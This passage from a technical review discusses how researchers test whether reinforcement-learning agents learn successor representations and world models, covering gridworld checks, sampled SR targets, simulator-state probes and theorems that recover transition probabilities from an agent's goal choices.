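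A small maze also offers favourable conditions for learning. A method that can't learn the SR of 400 states after thousands of visits to each is unlikely to learn the SR of a 3D world. Passing is less informative, because a method that works only under these conditions will pass too. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of methods that work in large environments pass a gridworld check, and so do 60% of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works at scale by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

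A failure isn't conclusive either, because the experimenter may have used the SR of the wrong policy or settings that didn't suit the maze. Small mazes aren't always the easiest. In the experiments by Gomez and colleagues, the weighted graph drawing objective failed in the smallest mazes but did well in some larger ones. The reconstruction agent's trouble with nearly identical pictures is another example. A failure counts against a method in general only if its cause would also be present in larger environments.

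Experimenters can make success more informative by repeating the check in mazes that get harder in one respect at a time. A 40 × 40 maze with four headings has 6,400 states, and its SR has 41 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. If the match declines steadily from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40, experimenters have little reason to expect a match in a larger world. Albers and colleagues report comparable learning curves in a 5 × 5 grid, an 8 × 8 grid and a partially observable hallway. This makes their finding more credible, although even the 8 × 8 grid has only 64 cells.

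### Sampled targets and simulator states

When no formula is practical, an experimenter can estimate the SR by placing the agent in a state, running its policy many times and averaging the discounted visits. This takes a lot of computation and a simulator that can start from any state. At γ = 0.99, a visit still has more than 1% of its original weight until about step 460. A hundred runs of that length from each of 400 states would take 18 million steps, far more than the agent took in training. In a continuous environment, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the experimenter also has to divide the space into regions or choose features, and the result depends on that choice.

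Noise in the estimated SR lowers the correlation even if the network matches the true SR exactly. The experimenter can measure this effect by making two independent estimates and correlating them. If they correlate at 0.64, an exact match will on average score about √0.64 = 0.8 against either one, and a true correlation of 0.33 will appear as 0.26.

Another substitute is the simulator's record of the true state, such as the positions and speeds of all objects. A probe can test whether an agent's activations contain this information, as Guo and colleagues did for position and heading. But an agent can represent where everything is without representing what will happen next, and this record doesn't exist outside simulators. Researchers can learn a simulator from data, but Jeen warns that learned simulators are only approximately correct and can be badly wrong outside their training data. A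 mismatch between an agent and a learned simulator could therefore come from an error in either one.

A target taken from the agent's own later moves, as in Sokoban, needs no model of the environment, but it can't show whether what the agent learned is correct.

### Theorems about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities. They recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, without examining its activations.

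The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that moving right from cell 2 of the corridor succeeds 80% of the time. One goal is to take a certain first action, then try this move ten times and succeed at most k times. The other is to take a different first action, then try the move ten times and succeed more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. At k = 7, the better choice is "more than 7", which has a probability of 0.68. At k = 8, it is "at most 8", with a probability of 0.62. A capable agent therefore switches goals between k = 7 and k = 8, which indicates a success rate of about 0.8.

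If the agent achieves every goal of up to n successive parts with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error in each estimated transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the bound is 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. The bound is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.01 and the same n, it is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than P itself.

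An experimenter who knows the transitions for every action can compute the SR of any policy, but errors may grow along the way. If T̂ is the estimated transition matrix and M̂ the SR computed from it, then

M̂ − M = γM̂(T̂ − T)M.

Each row of M and M̂ sums to 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ε in a row of T can cause an error of up to γε/(1 − γ)² in a row of M. This limit is 2ε at γ = 0.5 but 9,900ε at γ = 0.99.

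The theorem assumes a deterministic agent in a finite, fully observed environment where every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes the agent accepts many different goals, which most of the agents in the gridworld and Sokoban experiments do not. A network that always goes right in the corridor does its one task perfectly without having learned any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next step need not have learned the transitions.

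Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered transition probabilities still had a low average error. This is encouraging, though the environment has fewer states than most of the gridworlds that the theorem might replace. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also can't show where in the network the model is. A probe may succeed where this method fails, for example if an agent represents the transitions accurately but plans badly.

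*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The guarantee is weaker for random choices. With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and goals of 201 parts, the error is at most 0.066, compared with at most 0.042 for a deterministic agent. The guarantee also requires δ to be below ½, whereas the original theorem covers any agent with δ below 1 that can pursue long enough goals.
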